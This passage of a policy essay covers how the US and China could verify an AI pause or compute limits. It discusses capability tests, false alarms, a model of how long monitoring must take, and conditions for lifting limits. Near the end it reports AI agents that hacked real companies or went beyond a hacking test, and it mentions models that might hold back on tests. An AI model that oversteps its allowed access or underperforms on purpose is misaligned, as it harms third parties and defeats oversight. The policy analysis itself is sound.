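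Independent testers also work under conditions set by the companies. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. How much AI speeds up AI research may be what Washington and Beijing most want to know about each other, and Anthropic would not let a non-profit from its own country publish the details.

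### Can a lower score record restraint?

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

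The 81% score shows none of this by itself, because a less capable model, or a more capable one that was holding back, could get the same score. Only the comparison with the other version's 90.5% suggests restraint, and outsiders would need access to that version or to the training records to check it. The restraint also may not last, because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model further on the missing material.

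Even so, this is useful evidence that a developer will accept a lower score for safety, even though high scores bring prestige. An agreement could ask developers to report what they had removed and how much difference it made. It should not reward them for the size of the drop, or a company could build up a dangerous ability to take credit for removing it, much as factories produced more of the waste gas HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it.

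### League tables and the length of a lead

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the order of the models depends on the subject:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Both models are American, so their order matters little for diplomacy. If one were Chinese, each government could truthfully claim to be ahead.

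Analysts also use scores to estimate how far China is behind, by counting the months between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This measures how long China took to catch up in the past, using models that outsiders could test. It cannot show what either country has in its laboratories now. It also does not show how long China would take to get ahead, because following is easier than leading, especially for a company that can train on a rival's outputs.

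The same estimate can support opposite policies. An American official who wants to slow down can argue that a seven-month lead leaves time for more safety testing, while one who wants to speed up can say the lead could vanish within a year. Bessent insisted in November that American laboratories keep their lead, which suggests the second argument is more popular in Washington. A regular joint ranking would also show both governments how close the race was, and in Armstrong and his co-authors' model this knowledge can lead competitors to cut precautions.

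### Five questions for capability tests

Reporting only whether a model has a specified dangerous ability would give away less than a ranking. The two kinds of test compare as follows:

| | General score, such as a time horizon | Test for one dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track what matters? | Roughly, and best for work that a computer can mark | Well, if the conditions resemble real misuse |
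| Can the other side check it? | Only with access to the model | Only with access to the model, preferably without its safeguards |
| Can someone move it without changing the thing measured? | Yes, in either direction | Yes, mostly downwards if a high score brings obligations |
| What does disclosure give away? | Who is ahead | Less about who is ahead, but the tasks may teach methods of attack |
| What follows when it moves? | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed between the two governments |

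Neither kind of test is good enough to replace a count of chips, because a government can hide a model more easily than a data centre, and a low score proves little. Tests could still supplement the count if their results could add to a developer's obligations but never reduce them. A model produced by a very large training run would face inspection however badly it scored, and a smaller model would face the same inspection if tests showed it could break into a hardened network. Developers would then gain nothing by making a large model look weak, though they would still have a reason to hide what a small one could do.

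The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could begin with an open-weight model. American and Chinese evaluators could each download it, run the same hacking test and compare scores, as the friendly institutes did with Llama. Each side would reveal something about its methods but nothing about its own best models. Repeating the exercise would show how much honest results can differ, which the governments need to know before either accuses the other of faking a result.

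## Would an agreed indicator give governments time to act?

A count of chips or a capability test might show one government that the other had broken an agreement. The warning would be useful only if it was usually right and came early enough for a response to make a difference. These aims conflict because confirming a warning takes time, and the more chips a country adds, the less time it needs to benefit from cheating.

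### Most alarms could be false

Suppose a country secretly breaks an agreement in 2% of quarters. Its rival's checks catch 90% of these breaches, but they also raise an alarm in 5% of the quarters when nothing is wrong. With these invented figures, 1,000 quarters would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No breach | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. The checks are fairly accurate, but clean quarters are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Over ten years, a country that never cheated could expect two false accusations.

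An automatic penalty would therefore usually fall on a country that had complied with the agreement. That might be tolerable if the penalty were an extra inspection. It would be far worse if an alarm shut down data centres or ended a pause in AI development, because a faulty sensor could then restart the AI race.

A safer rule is for the first alarm to trigger only a second check. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both checks will flag about 16 real breaches and two or three false ones, so a double alarm is right 87% of the time. However, requiring both alarms means missing about four breaches in 20 instead of two. The checks also need to use different evidence so that their mistakes are independent. Two analysts reading the same electricity bill will probably make the same mistake, whereas an inspector who visits the building probably won't.

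### Sixteen weeks to a "plausible"

It can take months to find out whether a company has crossed a threshold, even when the company cooperates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had in mid-July, including how much they were speeding up its own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

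On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. This tentative finding came sixteen weeks after the date it concerned, even though METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. Brinsa reports that METR's estimates of the recent acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on an assumption about how hard the test tasks were, and that most of these estimates fitted the data about equally well. If a treaty had set its trigger at 2, one side could have reasonably argued that the trigger had been reached and the other that it had not.

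The effect of a company's own trigger also depends on how the company responds. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests put it past a "critical" threshold for hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). X-Risk Daily also reported that OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August because an AI agent it was testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face, the month before. OpenAI made both decisions itself, the first before release and the second only after the harm had occurred.

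Anthropic has moved away from fixed consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who objects that the company's current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that risks are under control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Governments would want the same flexibility, but rivals can't plan around a response that may not happen.

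### How the response window shrinks

Sixteen weeks might be soon enough if a cheater needed years to gain an advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers an AI leader and a follower six months behind that both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes improving its models, the leader must discover this and restart before the follower catches up.

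Once the leader stops, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the calculation, the gap is 100 units. A follower that has been keeping pace covers that distance in six months, or 16.7 units a month, with about 13.3 coming from the leader's ideas and 3.4 from its own research. When the gap has halved, the leader's ideas add only 6.6 units a month, and by the end the follower gains only the 3.4 from its own research. At this falling rate, closing the whole gap takes 12 months.

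The 12-month figure is an input to the model, not a result. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, and set the rate of learning to match.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips from its first day, so it closes the same gap faster. Detecting cheating within ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but after a year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

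In the second half of the model, Gan examines whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Gan values keeping the pause at 2.5 for each country and racing at 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the rival finds out too late and 1 if it finds out in time, because the race then resumes. If the chance that the rival finds out in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when q is about 32%.

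At the start, monitoring can be fairly slow. A system that takes 31 months on average to find a secret programme has a 32% chance of finding it within the first 12. As the window shrinks, the system has to work faster and costs more:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to find a secret programme | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
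| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is the value of pausing over racing. In Gan's example, that buys a system that takes 18 months on average to find a programme and has a 32% chance of finding one within 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race, even though their visible capabilities haven't changed since the pause began.

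Better terms can postpone this date. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, the pause will end before a state that cheats could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

Shared safety research also helps. Suppose the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring, so cooperation can last until month 25.5, which is still well short of the five years planned for Plan A's pause.

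### What the dates depend on

Gan presents all these dates as illustrations, and writes that there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and control in the payoffs. Several modelling choices could shift the date when cooperation ends by a year or more. The general argument is more reliable than any of the dates, since extra chips will help a cheat under a wide range of assumptions.

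One factor is how much the follower depends on the leader. In the main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and its own research amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. If 41% comes from the leader's ideas, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation ends at month 2.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, and an agreement can start only if monitoring is much cheaper. Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress supports a high level of dependence, but Chinese laboratories probably do more research of their own than the 1.7% figure implies.

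The growth of computing power matters just as much. If it doubles every three months instead of six, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Epoch AI recently estimated worldwide growth at 2.6-fold in a year, which is slower than the fourfold growth Gan assumes and would give governments more time. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would give them even more time, which is another reason to count chips as well as training runs.

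Gan also treats being overtaken as a defeat. Yet in the simulation, even a leader that never noticed the cheating and waited the full 36 months would be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating benefits a country only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it lets that country break into its rival's networks.

The more dangerous a government thinks a race would be, the more it wants an agreement, but its rival will also be less likely to believe that it would resume racing to enforce one. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but a full-speed race in the simulation has an 80% chance. If the payoffs use the simulation's risks instead, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to restart the race, so the rival would not believe a threat to restart. Safety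 research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Under these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Deterrence is also a weaker standard than many governments would accept. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the leader would need monitoring that finds a secret programme in about five months on average, according to Gan's formula. That monitoring would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. Defence ministries tend to plan for what a rival could do, so they may find a 32% chance of detection unconvincing even if it balances the payoffs.

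Finally, Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is true and public. If false alarms were possible, the leader would want a second check before restarting. If that check took two months, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Governments can shorten the check by agreeing in advance who will inspect, how quickly the other side must admit the inspectors and what happens if it refuses.

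### Deciding when to lift a limit

If an agreement survives, governments will eventually have to decide whether it is safe to loosen it. Earlier treaties offer little help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed nine agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly set out how a single state could leave.

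Finke considers a cap on training compute that governments would raise in steps, and judges the possible conditions for raising it by four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it. Verifiability means that all parties can tell whether they have met it. Preservation of sovereignty means that a state can still get out if it changes its mind about the risks. Precedent means that a similar condition has worked before. His ratings are qualitative judgements:

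| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, including safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
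| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. Finke would put accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would probably care more about being able to withdraw.

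Finke recommends postponing the hardest decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments had not accepted any conditions by then, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. He takes the Vienna Convention of 1985 as his model, which committed countries to research on the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set limits. Finke would impose the limits first because AI moves faster.

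A state could leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. An open withdrawal gives the other members more time to respond than a secret breach, because they find out on the first day.

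The main weakness is that the limits would lapse if negotiations failed. Any government that wanted the agreement to end could reject every condition and then refuse an extension. Companies that expected this could prepare to train heavily as soon as the limits lapsed. Finke recognises the same problem with fixed time limits. If the limits instead stayed until every government agreed to lift them, whichever country did better under them could keep them in place indefinitely.

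### Can governments measure progress in safety?

Safety research is the most relevant thing to measure, and Finke describes several possible tests. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe. Developers could be required to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, or to explain its outputs in terms of the concepts it uses internally. They could also show that a powerful model resists attempts to misuse it.

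The last test already exists in a rough form. Finke gives an example in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had raised a limit after the first result would have acted too soon. Finke does not recommend any of these tests as sufficient by itself.

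Anthropic's August report shows how difficult an overall rating would be. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims, most of which describe some risk as "low" or "unlikely". The overall rating has risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also downgraded an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. A treaty based on the original assessment would have depended on a safeguard that wasn't fully working.

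In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

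Their explanation reveals a problem for any agreement. A limit on AI keeps models weak, and weak models get a low risk rating. If that rating allowed governments to raise the limit, they would remove the main reason the rating was low. The two households at the well would make the same mistake if they got through a summer on 500 litres a day and concluded that they no longer needed a limit. A useful measure would have to show that safeguards would work on models more powerful than the agreement allowed.

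Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they saw examples missing from the public version of its report. A rival government with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view. But even the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their findings, although it did neither. The American and Chinese governments would be very unlikely to accept these terms for judging each other's companies.

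### What a clean record can prove

Counting incidents seems simpler, but years without serious harm from AI would be weak evidence that governments can relax, because disasters may be rare. If AI under an agreement had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 59% chance of five years without one (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The incident record would also cover only the systems that the limit allowed. Finke makes this objection himself and still rates the condition's accuracy as medium.

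His high rating for verifiability looks too generous, because the number of incidents found depends on how hard people look. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth case in them, from January, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company that had never looked could have reported none. If reporting no incidents would lift a limit, developers would have a reason to search less.

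Governments would need a rule for counting incidents as well as the definition that an incident channel requires. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, with its usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. That could count as nine incidents or as one badly set-up test. Public totals also mix different kinds of incident. One database that Finke cites has 370 incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors, so a rise in the total could reflect more criminals rather than more dangerous models. Someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could also cause incidents on purpose.

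A serious incident could postpone the next increase in a limit until investigators understood the cause, but a year without one would not by itself justify an increase. Raising the limit in small steps would also make mistakes less harmful, because developers would have to show that their safeguards worked on slightly stronger models before anyone could build much stronger ones.
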